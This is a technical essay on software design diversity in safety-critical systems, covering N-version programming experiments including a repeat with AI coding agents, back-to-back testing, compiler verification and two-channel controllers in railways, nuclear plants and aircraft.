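Kelly's rates may be high because his inputs included difficult cases. In the two large experiments, three versions together failed less often than one version, by a factor of about 18 in Knight and Leveson's and 30 in NASA's. If the NASA versions had failed independently, a 2oo3 vote would have failed at a rate of at most 3 × 0.006², or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. The actual rate was roughly twice that. For Knight and Leveson's programs, the actual rate was more than 30 times the rate under independence. These ratios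 are approximate because the published rates are rounded, but they suggest that the effect of shared failures varies a great deal between experiments.

All of these experiments are limited by their use of short programs written by students. Knight and Leveson's programs averaged about 550 lines. Professionals might make fewer mistakes, but they would not necessarily share fewer. Knight and Leveson suspect that students' errors are more random, and report that the version by their most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other versions.

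Hardly anyone has asked whether the money for a second version would be better spent on testing the first. Knight and Leveson cite one exception, in which Shimeall and Leveson compared the two approaches using eight versions and found that extensive testing was unlikely to reveal the faults behind coincident failures, perhaps because testers overlook the same cases as programmers.

### The same task with coding agents

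A *coding agent*, a language model that can write, run and correct programs by itself, can produce additional versions with little human work. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) used such agents to repeat the 1986 experiment, in which 27 programmers had each written a version. They combined 23 models, running in five agent tools, with three programming languages (Pascal, Python and Rust), which gave 69 configurations. Each configuration received the original specification and fifteen worked examples. Forty-eight produced programs that passed a 200-case acceptance test. Of the other 21, twelve never produced the required program, five produced programs that crashed and four produced programs that gave wrong answers.

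Of the 48 versions, 27 never failed on a million random inputs. The worst failed on 10,469 inputs, and the average was 387. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on about 115 inputs. They failed together on 429, 29 standard deviations more than expected.

Ron and colleagues trace most of the faulty versions to a mistake in two of the fifteen conditions. Both conditions depend on whether three points fit in a circle of a given radius. The program should find the smallest circle that contains all three points, but many versions calculated the *circumcircle*, which passes through all three and can be much larger. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest enclosing circle has a radius of 5 and the circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the limit is 6, the points fit, but a program with this mistake reports that they don't.

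Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but this error looks like a mistake in geometry, because the specification clearly requires a check of whether the points can lie within or on a circle. Their explanation is more convincing for two conditions about angles, where the specification allows two formulas that are equal in exact arithmetic but give different answers when rounded to six digits. The cosine mistake of 1986 arose from the same rounding.

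The published totals fit a simple pattern. Eighteen versions failed on the same 419 inputs, and sixteen of these failed on no others. Two more versions both failed on a separate set of 10 inputs, and the last faulty version never failed together with another. This pattern accounts for the 429 inputs with joint failures. It also accounts for a result that matters more for two channels, which is that in 121 of the 210 possible pairs of faulty versions, both versions failed on exactly the same inputs. These are the 120 pairs among the sixteen versions and the pair that shared 10 inputs.

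If two such versions also gave the same wrong results, a comparator would never detect a fault in either. Ron and colleagues do not report whether the wrong results were identical. Each condition is either true or false, so two programs that get the same condition wrong on the same input give the same wrong value. They could still differ elsewhere in the 241 results, but identical outputs seem likely when both make the same mistake about circles.

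Using different tools helped only slightly. Of the 52 faulty pairs from the same agent tool, 34 failed on identical inputs, compared with 87 of the 158 from different tools. Using different languages did not prevent shared failures either, as 81 of the 146 faulty pairs in different languages failed on identical inputs.

### What voting achieved

Ron and colleagues also simulated a 2oo3 vote for each of the 17,296 possible groups of three versions. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group, and 11,844 groups never failed. They conclude that N-version programming with agents is useful despite the shared failures.

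This conclusion needs a qualification, because 27 of the versions were already faultless. A group with at least two faultless versions cannot lose a vote, whatever the third one does. The number of such groups is

C(27,3) + 21 × C(27,2) = 2,925 + 7,371 = 10,296,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k versions from n. At least 10,296 of the 11,844 failure-free groups, or 87%, therefore owe their result to having two faultless members. Only the remaining 1,548 show faulty versions outvoting or compensating for each other's mistakes. There were 7,000 groups with at least two faulty versions, so this happened in 22% of the cases where diversity had to do the work.

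The same counts can be used to compare the two experiments as sources of channel pairs. The table's figures for pairs are derived from the published totals, and all failure counts are per million inputs.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Mean failures of one version | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs with two or more failures, if independent | 127 | 115 |
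| Inputs with two or more failures, observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Mean joint failures of a pair | 13 | 57 |
| Chance that the second fails when the first has failed | 1.8% | 15% |
| Mean failures under a 2oo3 vote | 37 | 131 |

The agents' programs were individually more reliable than the 1986 programs, but less effective in pairs. The independence test does not show this because it counts an input once, whether two versions fail on it or eighteen do. By that test the agents' programs did better, with less than four times the expected number of joint failures, compared with ten times in 1986. But in the 2026 experiment, 18 of the 48 versions (38%) failed on each of the 419 inputs. In 1986, no more than 8 of the 27 versions failed on the same input, and more than three failed together on only 361 inputs.

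The 15% exceeds the one in ten that the N+1 rule implies. Without the version that failed 10,469 times, the figure would be about 30%, because nearly all the remaining failures would be shared. On average, two programs from this population would not qualify for the extra level of systematic capability, even though different tools and models wrote them.

The comparison has limits. Knight and Leveson drew their inputs from a pattern of use that Boeing engineers considered realistic, while Ron and colleagues sampled the whole input range uniformly. A single model also contributed as many as three of the 48 versions. And the result depends heavily on one mistake, which better testing would have exposed. A fault that affects 419 inputs in a million has an 8% chance of showing up in 200 random tests, but a 99% chance in 11,000. When programs are cheap to generate, screening them more thoroughly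 against a trusted reference may help more than adding a second version.

The Shape of Code gives slightly different counts of joint failures for each language (424 to 426, compared with 419 from Ron and colleagues) but reaches the same conclusion. It also suggests that programming language matters little, since mistakes and assumptions tend not to depend on the language.

### Which differences help

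Both experiments used one specification, so they can't show whether their results are typical. Programming contests avoid this limitation because they attract many solutions to each of many problems. In 2008 van der Meulen and Revilla used thousands of contest programs to study diversity among human programmers.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models attempt 224 contest problems that were neither too easy nor too hard. Each model attempted each problem five times for every combination of five programming languages and three kinds of prompt, producing about 200,000 programs. The researchers discarded the 41% that failed a few basic tests. Of the rest, about two thirds were fully correct and the others passed only some of the remaining tests.

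For each pair of faulty programs, the researchers compared the number of shared test failures with the number expected by chance, given how many tests each program failed. On ordinary inputs, 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than chance would explain. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the figure was 72%. This is a concern for protective systems, which mostly have to act in unusual conditions.

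Nogueira and colleagues then measured how much of the possible benefit a majority vote achieves. For example, if individual versions solve 80% of problems, and a vote solves 84% when independent failures would have given 90%, the vote has achieved 0.4 of the possible gain. The table gives this share for groups of three versions.

| What varies between versions | All three the same | At least two different |
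|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Changing the model helped most, and changing the prompt hardly mattered. Even with different models, voting achieved less than half of the gain in reliability that independent failures would allow, and groups of five did no better than groups of three by this measure. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one version to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. Model pairs differed widely. OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash shared the fewest failures, and groups of three drawn from these two models achieved 0.59 of the possible gain.

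No combination was more reliable than the best single model. GPT-OSS alone solved 98% of problems, while the strongest combination, groups that mixed it with GPT-4.1 mini, solved 97%. The comparison covers only programs that passed the basic tests, and a majority vote is a harder standard than the vessel's 1oo2 arrangement. But a company that chooses a weaker model for diversity should check that the pair fails less often than the better program alone.

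The results may not carry over to other models or to larger programs. Nogueira and colleagues left out the largest models, partly because of cost. They argue that contest problems are a best case for independence because their specifications are precise, so ambiguous industrial requirements would probably produce more shared failures. Their calculation of how many shared failures to expect by chance also assumes that all tests within a category are equally hard. Some of the excess may therefore reflect variation in difficulty, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, rather than a mistake the programs share, although it weakens a two-channel system equally in either case.

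They also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand and found that different patterns of failure often had the same cause. For one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different ways, but most contained the same error. The task was to determine from the layout of a grid whether certain values were connected, but these programs relied on overall quantities such as the grid's dimensions. Brilliant and colleagues found the opposite, that apparently different errors caused failures on the same inputs. Different failures with the same cause are the more favourable case for a comparator, because two channels built on the same misconception will still disagree whenever it makes only one of them fail. Each such disagreement gives the engineers a chance to discover the error in both.

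## Comparing two versions before release

Engineers can use back-to-back testing to look for such disagreements before a system enters service. Researchers who compare compilers and other tools this way call it *differential testing*.

### The procedure

For the vessel's two shutdown programs, A and B, the work goes as follows:

1. The testers generate inputs, such as random pressure histories, pressures that hover around 2.6 bar, and recordings from a similar plant with a lost signal added.
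2. They run both programs on every input and record the outputs, along with intermediate values such as the calculated pressure.
3. A script lists every difference larger than an agreed tolerance.
4. For each difference, the testers work out the right answer. The cause may be a mistake in A, a mistake in B, or a specification that allows both answers.
5. They correct whatever was wrong and run all the inputs again, because one fault can hide another.

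The first step takes less work than ordinary testing, where someone has to work out the right answer to every test in advance, which limits the number of tests. Here the testers need the right answer only where the programs differ. The slip that had a 77% chance of going undetected in Knight and Leveson's acceptance test would have a chance of about two in a million of going undetected in 10,000 automatic comparisons with a correct program.

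The second version can also be an earlier version of the same program. *Software reliability through fault-avoidance and fault-tolerance* examines back-to-back testing as a way to check a modified or ported program against its predecessor. How well this works depends partly on how much has changed and how often both versions fail together. If the new program inherits an old fault, the comparison will not reveal it.

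### Faults that leave no difference

| Program A | Program B | Result of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | difference, fault found |
| wrong | wrong, with another answer | difference, both faults open to discovery |
| wrong | wrong, with the same answer | no difference, faults missed |
| right | right, with another answer | difference, false alarm |

The case in the third row is more common than it may seem. A shutdown program's final output is only "open" or "closed", so if both versions are wrong, their outputs always match. For example, if the pressure is 2.7 bar and unrelated mistakes make A calculate 1.35 bar and B calculate 0.9 bar, both leave the valve closed. Comparing the calculated pressures would expose both mistakes.

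*Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) gives another reason to compare intermediate values. Suppose the vessel's program opens the valve if the pressure is too high, the temperature is too high or an operator has pressed a button. A mistake in the pressure condition changes the output only when the other two conditions are false. If 95% of the tests simulate overheating, only 5% can reveal the mistake. Bishop calls this *error masking*. It also makes programs with unrelated internal errors fail together, because the same inputs expose both errors. The remedy is to include many tests in which only one condition is true, or to compare the conditions separately.

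Intermediate comparisons require both teams to calculate the same quantities at the same points. This fixes part of the design, and Bishop warns that it could make the programs less diverse.

### Two correct programs that disagree

Two correct programs can also give different results. When they compare a calculated value with a limit, small differences in rounding can put their values on opposite sides of it. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989) gave this problem its name in *The Consistent Comparison Problem in N-Version Software*.

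Suppose the vessel's transmitter sends 4 to 20 milliamps for pressures from 0 to 4 bar, so 2.6 bar corresponds to 14.40 milliamps. Program A uses the exact current, and program B first rounds it to the nearest 0.01 milliamps. At a true pressure of 2.599 bar, the current is 14.396 milliamps. A calculates 2.599 bar and leaves the valve closed, while B rounds the current to 14.40, calculates 2.600 bar and opens it. Both results are accurate to within 0.00125 bar, which is far closer than the vessel needs.

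The two programs disagree at every pressure between 2.59875 and 2.6 bar. Of a million random pressures between 0 and 4 bar, about 310 fall in that range. Good testers would concentrate on pressures between 2.5 and 2.7 bar, which raises the number to about 6,250.

Rounding both programs' results before comparing them doesn't solve the problem. If they round to the nearest 0.01 bar, calculated pressures of 2.5949 and 2.5951 become 2.59 and 2.60, so the programs still disagree, but at a different pressure.

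Testers can reduce the false alarms by comparing the pressures at which the two programs open the valve and ignoring small differences. Suppose they run 1,000 tests, raising the pressure slowly in each. Harmless differences between the two opening pressures vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.005 bar. In one test, a fault in B shifts its opening pressure by a further 0.02 bar.

| Tolerance | False alarms in 1,000 tests | Chance of noticing the fault |
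|---|---|---|
| 0.005 bar | 317 | 99.9% |
| 0.010 bar | 46 | 98% |
| 0.015 bar | 3 | 84% |
| 0.020 bar | fewer than 1 | 50% |
| 0.030 bar | practically none | 2% |

A fault that shifts the opening pressure by 0.05 bar would almost certainly show up at any of these tolerances, and a limit of 26 bar would be obvious. The tolerance therefore determines which small faults the testers accept. If the vessel can safely withstand 2.7 bar, missing a shift of 0.02 bar does no harm. Testers should base the tolerance on this safety margin, because if they widen it until the false alarms stop, they may accept a shift that matters.

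A tolerance does not help when two different actions are equally correct. In Bishop's example, a railway interlocking program may stop either of two trains to let the other pass, and two correct programs may choose differently. Either the specification has to define the choice, or the programs have to agree on it as they run. This is less of a problem in protective systems, because either answer is acceptable at the limit and new readings soon resolve the difference. Testers can therefore ignore a difference that lasts only one or two readings.

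### The Project on Diverse Software

Bishop and colleagues tried the method on the over-power trip of a nuclear reactor, a function much like the vessel's. *PODS* (1986) describes how three teams, in England, Norway and Finland, wrote programs to the same requirement, tested them independently, and then ran them against each other in a test harness to find the remaining faults. The teams had experienced programmers and good quality control, and between them they used two specification methods and two programming languages.

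The comparison exposed seven faults, all caused by omissions and ambiguities in the requirements specification rather than by design or coding errors. Five faults each appeared in only one program, and the other two each appeared in two programs. The third program revealed the shared faults because it differed from the other two. A project with only two programs might have missed a shared fault, because in one of the three possible pairs both programs contain it, and comparing them would probably have shown no difference.

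A later project measured how many faults the method finds, using earlier versions of the same programs that still contained many more faults. Comparison revealed 31 of the 33 known faults. The researchers found the other two by comparing the corrected programs with the final programs of the original project. One was a small calculation error within the agreed tolerance, and the other may not have been a fault, since the specification reasonably allowed it. This second comparison also uncovered a fault shared by the original "perfect" programs and caused by an incorrect acceptance test.

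A success rate of 31 in 33 is impressive, but the programs were small and the function simple. Bishop was also the first author of the original study, so his favourable view of the method needs support from other groups.

### Voting and self-checks

Leveson, Cha, Knight and Shimeall (1990) compared voting with *self-checks*, code that tests a program's own results as it runs. They used the launch interceptor task from Knight and Leveson's experiment. Twenty-four programmers each wrote checks from the specification alone and then added checks to an existing version of the program. The researchers ran the modified programs and compared the errors that the checks and voting caught.

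According to Bishop, comparing versions revealed 18 of 27 faults, the same number as the more laborious alternatives, though not all the same faults. Self-checks exposed some that a vote among 28 versions had missed on a million random inputs, because a check can examine intermediate values and the vote covered only final results. However, some programmers were much better than others at writing self-checks, and many checks reported errors that did not exist.

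*An experiment in software fault elimination and fault tolerance*, a thesis, compares voting, built-in checks, testing, code reading and automatic analysis of how data flow through a program, all on one set of independently written versions. Bishop also cites a 1988 comparison of five methods by Leveson and Shimeall. Back-to-back testing did as well as any other method in that study, but found only 123 of 270 faults, or 46%.

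The way the researchers counted faults may explain part of the gap between 46% and the reactor project's 94%. In the two experiments led by Leveson, a fault counted as found only if a majority of versions outvoted the faulty one. Suppose programs A and B share a fault that makes them leave a valve closed at 2.7 bar, while program C correctly opens it. C loses the vote, so the fault goes uncounted. In the reactor project, any difference led the researchers to examine all three programs. They also retested the programs after each correction, which uncovered faults that earlier faults had hidden. Engineers testing before release should therefore treat a vote only as a hint about which program to examine first.

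### Testing compilers against each other

Even if both shutdown programs are correct, a faulty compiler can introduce a mistake into the code that runs. Testing compilers against each other is a well-established use of the method. A program generator produces thousands of random programs, each of which ends by printing a number calculated from its variables. Testers compile each program with several compilers and run the results. If the printed numbers differ, at least one compiler has probably made a mistake.

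Each random program must have only one correct meaning. The C standard leaves some behavior open, such as the order in which a program evaluates a function's arguments, so two correct compilers may produce different results. The generator has to avoid code whose result depends on such behavior, or the testers will spend their time on false alarms.

### A verifier and a reference that can run

A *verifier* is a program that tries to prove that another program can never violate a safety rule. It first translates that program into a mathematical model, and a mistake in this translation can make the proof worthless. In *K-ESBMC* (July 2026), Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior tested the translation used by ESBMC-PLC, a verifier for programs in *ladder diagram*, a graphical language for industrial controllers that resembles relay wiring. They wrote a precise, executable definition of the language, ran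 each test program under it, and compared the outcome with the verifier's verdict.

The two agreed on the vast majority of programs and disagreed on three. All three disagreements came from the verifier's handling of timers, which failed in two ways:

- **Skipping the timer.** In a stairwell controller, the light stays on for a set time after the motion sensor stops detecting anyone. This violates the program's stated safety rule, under which the light may be on only while the sensor is active. The verifier ignored the timer and certified the program as safe.
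- **Leaving the timer's output free.** In another file format, the verifier allowed a timer to switch on or off at any moment. It then reported violations that no real timer could produce.

The first error is the dangerous one. If the vessel's program waited five seconds before opening the valve, to avoid reacting to brief pressure spikes, a verifier that ignored the timer could wrongly confirm that the valve opens within two seconds.

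To settle the disagreements, Dantas and colleagues used OpenPLC, an open-source system that runs such programs on real controllers. They had also used OpenPLC's timers to check their definition, which weakens the support OpenPLC gives it. If those timers departed from the language standard, the definition and OpenPLC would share the error. Two other verification tools gave the same result on the timers, but one worked from code that OpenPLC's translator had produced, so the other, NuSMV, is better evidence. The researchers also proved mathematically that their definition matches the standard for simple logic and latches, but they did not prove this for timers, where all the disagreements arose.

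### Checking generated code in a nuclear platform

Normal software production for TELEPERM XS, a nuclear reactor protection system made by the French company Framatome, includes a comparison step. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes how it works. Berard and Kreckel both work for Framatome, so this is the manufacturer's own account.

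Engineers draw the safety function as a diagram of connected blocks, which they choose from a library of more than 100 tested types. For the vessel, one block might read the pressure, a second compare it with 2.6 bar and a third open the valve. One tool turns the diagram into C code. A separate verifier then reads both the diagram and the code and checks that:

- the code contains every block in the diagram, with the right settings, and no others
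- the inputs, outputs and network messages match
- every connection runs between the same blocks as in the diagram
- each block runs after the blocks that supply its inputs

If the comparison block ran before the reading block, for example, it would use the pressure from the previous cycle. The last check must allow blocks that do not depend on each other to run in any order. A verifier that required one fixed order would reject correct code, much as a comparator with no tolerance rejects harmless rounding.

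The verifier doesn't produce a second program, so it is simpler to write than another code generator. Framatome requires that it share no source code with the generator, because a fault in shared code could both cause an error and hide it. The two tools could still be built on the same misunderstanding of what a block diagram means, though the checks are simple enough to make this unlikely.

The second stage begins only if the verifier finds no error. In this stage, the CompCert compiler turns the C code into machine instructions. CompCert's developers have proved mathematically that its translation preserves the meaning of a program, and a proof-checking program confirms the proof each time anyone builds the compiler. Unlike differential testing, which covers only a sample, the proof covers every program the compiler accepts. Berard and Kreckel cite studies with artificially generated C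 programs that found orders of magnitude fewer mistakes in CompCert than in ordinary compilers.

The proof does not cover the whole compiler. One unproven part produced the instructions for copying blocks of data, which Framatome's generated code does very often. To make those copies faster, Berard and Kreckel wrote a proven replacement instead of adding complicated changes to the unproven part. Neither the proof nor the verifier can detect a mistake in the original diagram, such as a limit of 26 bar.

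### When the specification is the fault

Bishop accepts that when a requirement is clear but wrong, a shared specification leads both teams into the same mistake, which is a common objection to back-to-back testing. Many specification errors, however, are incomplete or ambiguous passages that each team has to interpret. Suppose the vessel's specification does not state what to do when the transmitter's signal disappears. One team's program may open the valve, and the other's may keep using the last reading. Each program looks reasonable by itself, but comparing them reveals the gap in the specification.

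The chance of finding an ambiguity depends on how evenly programmers split between its possible readings. If a share q of them would choose one reading and the rest the other, two independent teams differ with probability 2q(1 − q).

| Share who choose the more popular reading | Two teams differ | At least one of three teams differs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 90% | 18% | 27% |
| 99% | 2% | 3% |

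The method therefore works best on wording that programmers are about equally likely to read either way. If 90% of programmers would choose the wrong reading, there is an 81% chance that both teams do so and the comparison does not detect the error.

Ordinary testing is especially poor at finding these errors, because the person who writes the tests works from the same specification. In a reactor-trip experiment at the German research centre KFK, the teams made 12 specification faults and 92 others. After acceptance testing, 10 of the 12 remained, compared with 8 of the 92. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability*, an analysis of the twenty NASA versions, also supports this. It lists 61 faults, seven of which were similar in several versions. Only two of these seven were difficult to find, and both came from ambiguities in the specification. The other 54 faults, or 89%, had no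 counterpart in another version, so comparing pairs could have exposed them.

Teams can remove many ambiguities earlier by asking questions. In the NASA experiment, teams asked an average of 150 questions each, which overloaded the coordinator. In a later flight-control experiment with a better initial specification, the average was 11, and no specification faults remained after acceptance testing. The coordinator sent every correction to all the teams, so a mistaken answer would have spread to every version.

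A recent project at the GSI particle accelerator centre in Germany made correcting the requirements part of the procedure. Its program keeps people out of areas with dangerous radiation, and it has too many possible configurations to test them all. *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, 2025) describes how three separate teams divided the work. GSI engineers wrote the requirements, one team at the physics laboratory CERN wrote the program, and another CERN team compared the two with a verifier. Whenever the verifier found a discrepancy, the requirement engineers and the programmers traced its cause and corrected the requirements, the program or both. They repeated this until no discrepancies remained, and the paper reports that the requirements became less ambiguous as a result.

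## Two-channel systems in service

When two channels are compared in service instead of in testing, the designers have to decide in advance what to compare, how long a difference may last and what the equipment does if it lasts longer.

### One proved model, two compilers

The French company CLEARSY makes a small safety controller, which it first developed for railways. Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues, most of whom work for the company, describe how the controller works in *The CLEARSY Safety Platform* (2020).

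Engineers write the safety function as a mathematical model in the B language, with a specification and an implementation, and prove that the two agree. Two sets of tools then translate the same implementation into machine code. CLEARSY's own compiler does this directly, while the other set translates it into C and compiles that with GCC, a widely used compiler. The controller has two microcontrollers of the same type, and each runs both translations, so four instances of the function run at once.

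In every cycle, each microcontroller reads the inputs, runs the two translations one after the other, and compares their variables in memory. The two microcontrollers also compare their variables with each other at least every 50 milliseconds. Slower checks test for corrupted program memory and for outputs that do not match the command. After any mismatch, the controller switches off all its outputs and does nothing more until someone resets it. An output can be on only while both microcontrollers are running, because one supplies the power and the other the command. If the controller held the vessel's relief valve closed, the failure of either microcontroller would open it.

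The speed of the comparison matters for random hardware failures. Suppose each of two processors fails at a rate λ, and the comparator finds a mismatch within t hours. Either processor can fail first, at a combined rate of 2λ, and the other must then fail within t, so

rate of undetected double failures = 2λ × λt = 2λ²t.

Lecomte and colleagues take λ as 10⁻⁵ per hour, the value given in the standards for a commercial microcontroller. With t at 50 milliseconds, the rate is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per hour, far below the SIL 4 limit of 10⁻⁸. The SIL 4 claim depends almost entirely on excluding common causes, because the controller would exceed that limit if more than one failure in a thousand affected both processors at once and in the same way.

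The same is true of compiler errors. Nobody has proved the tools correct. Framatome uses a proven compiler for TELEPERM XS, while CLEARSY relies on the running controller to detect compiler errors. Lecomte and colleagues, citing the standards, assume that two independently developed toolchains never produce the same wrong behaviour. Once the safety analysis has ruled out common causes, they consider identical failures less likely than the atmosphere disappearing.

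That is a strong claim without a measurement, because independently written programs have often failed together. It is more plausible for compilers than for whole programs, since both toolchains translate a small, restricted language and would have to produce the same wrong value to fail together. CLEARSY could check the claim by testing the two toolchains against each other on random models.

The comparison cannot find an error in the B model, because all four instances contain it. The proof fails if the implementation has 26 bar where the specification has 2.6, but if both have 26 bar, neither the proof nor the comparison exposes the mistake. Mistakes can also enter before the model exists. In a trial with French railway signalling, engineers converted drawings of relay circuits into B by clicking on each component. A tool then redrew the circuit from the entered data so that they could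 compare it with the original. Checking the resulting model against stated properties also exposed a mistake in the translator that all four instances would have repeated.

### One processor, two forms of the program

Some fail-safe industrial controllers manage with a single processor. They run the safety program and then a transformed copy of it, and compare the two results. For logic, the copy can work with opposites. Suppose the vessel may run only if the pressure and the temperature are both acceptable:

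run = pressure OK AND temperature OK

stop = pressure not OK OR temperature not OK.

The copy stores its result in inverted form, so the two stored values must always be opposites. If a faulty memory cell makes the original read "pressure OK" during a surge, the original calculates "run" while the copy, which keeps its data elsewhere, calculates "stop". The two stored values are then the same, so the comparison fails and the controller switches off its outputs.

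The copy can multiply every number by a constant, such as 61. A pressure of 2.70 bar, stored as 270, becomes 16,470, and the limit of 260 becomes 15,860. Every valid result in the copy is a multiple of 61, so a random corruption has about a 1 in 61 chance of looking valid. A larger constant reduces that chance.

The copy of the program differs from the original in its data and instructions, so comparing the two can expose a damaged memory cell, a faulty arithmetic unit and some compiler errors. It does not expose programming mistakes, because a tool derives the copy from the original. If a programmer enters the wrong pressure value, such as 26 bar, the copy contains the same value in another form. A frozen processor cannot report its own failure, so separate hardware has to switch off the outputs when valid results stop arriving.

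Designers can also pair two complete safety controllers, as Medvedík, Ždánsky and colleagues (2022) do in *Safety of Control Systems with Dual Architecture Based on PLCs*. Their example is "muting", which briefly suspends a light curtain, for instance to let material through. Each controller sends the other the state of its function. If the two states differ for longer than a set number of milliseconds, a comparator sets the outputs to zero.

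By the formula 2λ²t, a pair of controllers with a detection time of one hour stays at the SIL 4 limit if each controller fails once in 1.6 years. With a detection time of 24 hours, each may fail only once in 7.9 years. Both figures come from Medvedík and colleagues' tables and apply only to independent hardware failures. Medvedík and colleagues also look for a tool that can generate programs for different controllers from one state diagram. Such a tool saves work, but a mistake in the diagram would affect both controllers.

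### Flight-control computers

An aircraft has no safe state in flight, so switching off the outputs is not enough. Airbus therefore designs each flight-control computer to shut itself off safely and keeps others ready to take over. Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris of Airbus describe this arrangement in *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*.

Each computer has a command channel, which moves the control surfaces, and a monitoring channel, which checks it. The two channels have separate processors, memories and power supplies of the same basic design, but run different software. On the A320, according to Ashmore and colleagues, a difference between the channels counts as a failure only if it exceeds a threshold for a given time. Relays then disconnect the computer, and a standby takes over almost at once. For pitch control on the A340-600, four computers are available and one is enough. Three would meet the safety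 objectives, and the fourth allows the aircraft to take off with one out of order.

Airbus also uses two types of computer. On the A380, the primary and secondary types have different processors, coding tools and functional specifications. The secondary type performs fewer functions, which makes it simpler and, in Traverse and colleagues' view, more robust. The two types do not check each other's commands, so if a primary computer's command and monitoring channels produce the same wrong output, the comparator will not disconnect the computer.

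Airbus has also found that isolating the teams does not guarantee different hardware. With fewer component suppliers, two teams that choose parts independently are increasingly likely to choose some of the same ones. The teams now agree on which parts each will use to keep the hardware diverse.

Boeing's 777 has three identical primary flight computers, each with three processing lanes. The lanes use processors from Intel, Motorola and AMD, with a different compiler for each. Each computer uses the median of the three results. If the lanes command 2.0, 2.1 and 9.0 degrees, the output is 2.1, and the faulty lane has little effect even before a monitor detects it. According to FlightGlobal, an aviation news site, when one lane fails, only that lane shuts down, and a second failure in the same computer shuts that computer down. The aircraft may fly indefinitely with one of its nine lanes out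 of order.

Sources disagree about the 777's software. Ashmore and colleagues write that a different team developed it for each lane, all in Ada. Garlington (1996), writing from Lockheed in a newsgroup post, recalled that the lanes used the same source code, built with three compilers. Ashmore and colleagues' account is more formal, but they also conclude that most of the difference between the lanes comes from the processors and compilers. In an earlier Boeing project that led to the 777 system, separate teams had to ask so many questions about the requirements that they lost their independence.

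The table shows which mistakes each comparison can expose, based on what the channels have in common. "Yes" assumes that the channels do not make the same mistake.

| Comparison | Coding mistake | Compiler error | Processor design error | Error in shared requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEARSY, two translations of one model | No, but proof can find it | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Safety program and transformed copy | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |
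| Airbus, command and monitoring channels | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |
| Boeing 777 lanes, if the source code is the same | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Boeing 777 lanes, if separate teams wrote the code | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The last column matters most, according to Hübener, Luckner and Weber (2024) in *Evaluation of an Independent Flight Control Law Monitor*, a project for the European aviation safety agency EASA. They write that nearly all serious incidents and accidents involving software come from flawed requirements, while dissimilar lanes usually implement the same requirements. They tried adding a monitor with its own, much simpler requirements. One of its 24 checks trips if the pilot moves the stick more than halfway to one side and the aircraft rolls at less than 3.4 degrees a second.

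In 857 simulated flights with 26 kinds of failure, the monitor detected 17 kinds every time. Its lowest detection rate was 37.5%, for a protection function that switched on by mistake and stopped the aircraft from responding to pitch commands. Hübener and colleagues had no real requirement errors to test, so they imitated the likely effects, such as a rudder moving to its limit or an excessive gain. The results therefore show how well the monitor detects symptoms they anticipated.

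They also ran 1,348 simulations without failures. Two checks raised false alarms in normal operation, one of them in 15.5% of those tests. Several others did so only in violent gusts or manoeuvres. These false alarms occurred in up to 22% of tests with a gust that an aircraft meets about once in 70,000 flight hours. If a check tripped in every such gust, it would raise 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ false alarms per flight hour, more than the 10⁻⁵ they consider acceptable.

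### An emergency stop with injected faults

Engineers can test a comparator by *fault injection*, causing faults on purpose and observing the response. Wen and Tan (2026) did this in *An ISO 13849 compatible Emergency Stop System*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology with Volvo Group. They built the two channels on one chip. Channel A runs on a Cortex-R5 processor, and channel B on a MicroBlaze, a processor formed from the chip's programmable logic. The channels have different source code, memory layouts and self-tests, but follow the same state diagram.

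Each channel reads its own contacts on the stop button. Every 5 milliseconds it sends the other channel a message with its stop request, its health status, a sequence number and a checksum. If the channels disagree for 30 milliseconds, or valid messages stop for that long, the receiving channel enters an error state and stays there until someone resets it.

Wen and Tan unplugged each of channel B's two inputs in turn, then sent commands that made B report itself unhealthy in two ways. Channel A detected all four faults, and B detected the same four in A. Even if these eight faults are typical of those in service, detecting all of them shows with 95% confidence only that coverage is at least about 69%. Showing at least 96% coverage with the same confidence would require testing 74 representative faults and detecting every one.

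Several of the commands also bypassed the test they were meant to exercise. For example, the memory fault command set the fault flag without changing the memory, so it checked that the channel reacts to a detected fault but not that it would detect a real one.

Wen and Tan instead calculated the published diagnostic coverage by matching each measure to a typical value in ISO 13849-1, the machinery standard, and averaging the values.

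| Part of the channel | Channel A | Channel B |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 99% | 99% |
| Logic | 90% | 80% |
| Outputs | 99% | 99% |
| Average | 96% | 93% |

The logic figure is an average of three values, for the processor, the changing memory and the fixed memory. Channel B gets only 60% for its processor because its self-tests are less thorough. The thesis gives the minimum for each value as 60% in one place and 90% in another, and channel B would fail the 90% minimum.

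The 99% for the outputs is the most doubtful figure. The channels compare their decisions, but nothing checks whether the outputs carry them out, and Wen and Tan did not build a final stage to combine the two channels. Without any credit for the outputs, the averages would fall to 63% and 60%, far below the 90% the design needs. A simple average also gives the three parts equal weight, as if they failed equally often.

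In the error state, a channel withdraws its stop request and reports a fault. If the missing final stage acted only on stop requests, it would let the machine keep running, so it would also have to stop the machine when either channel reported a fault.

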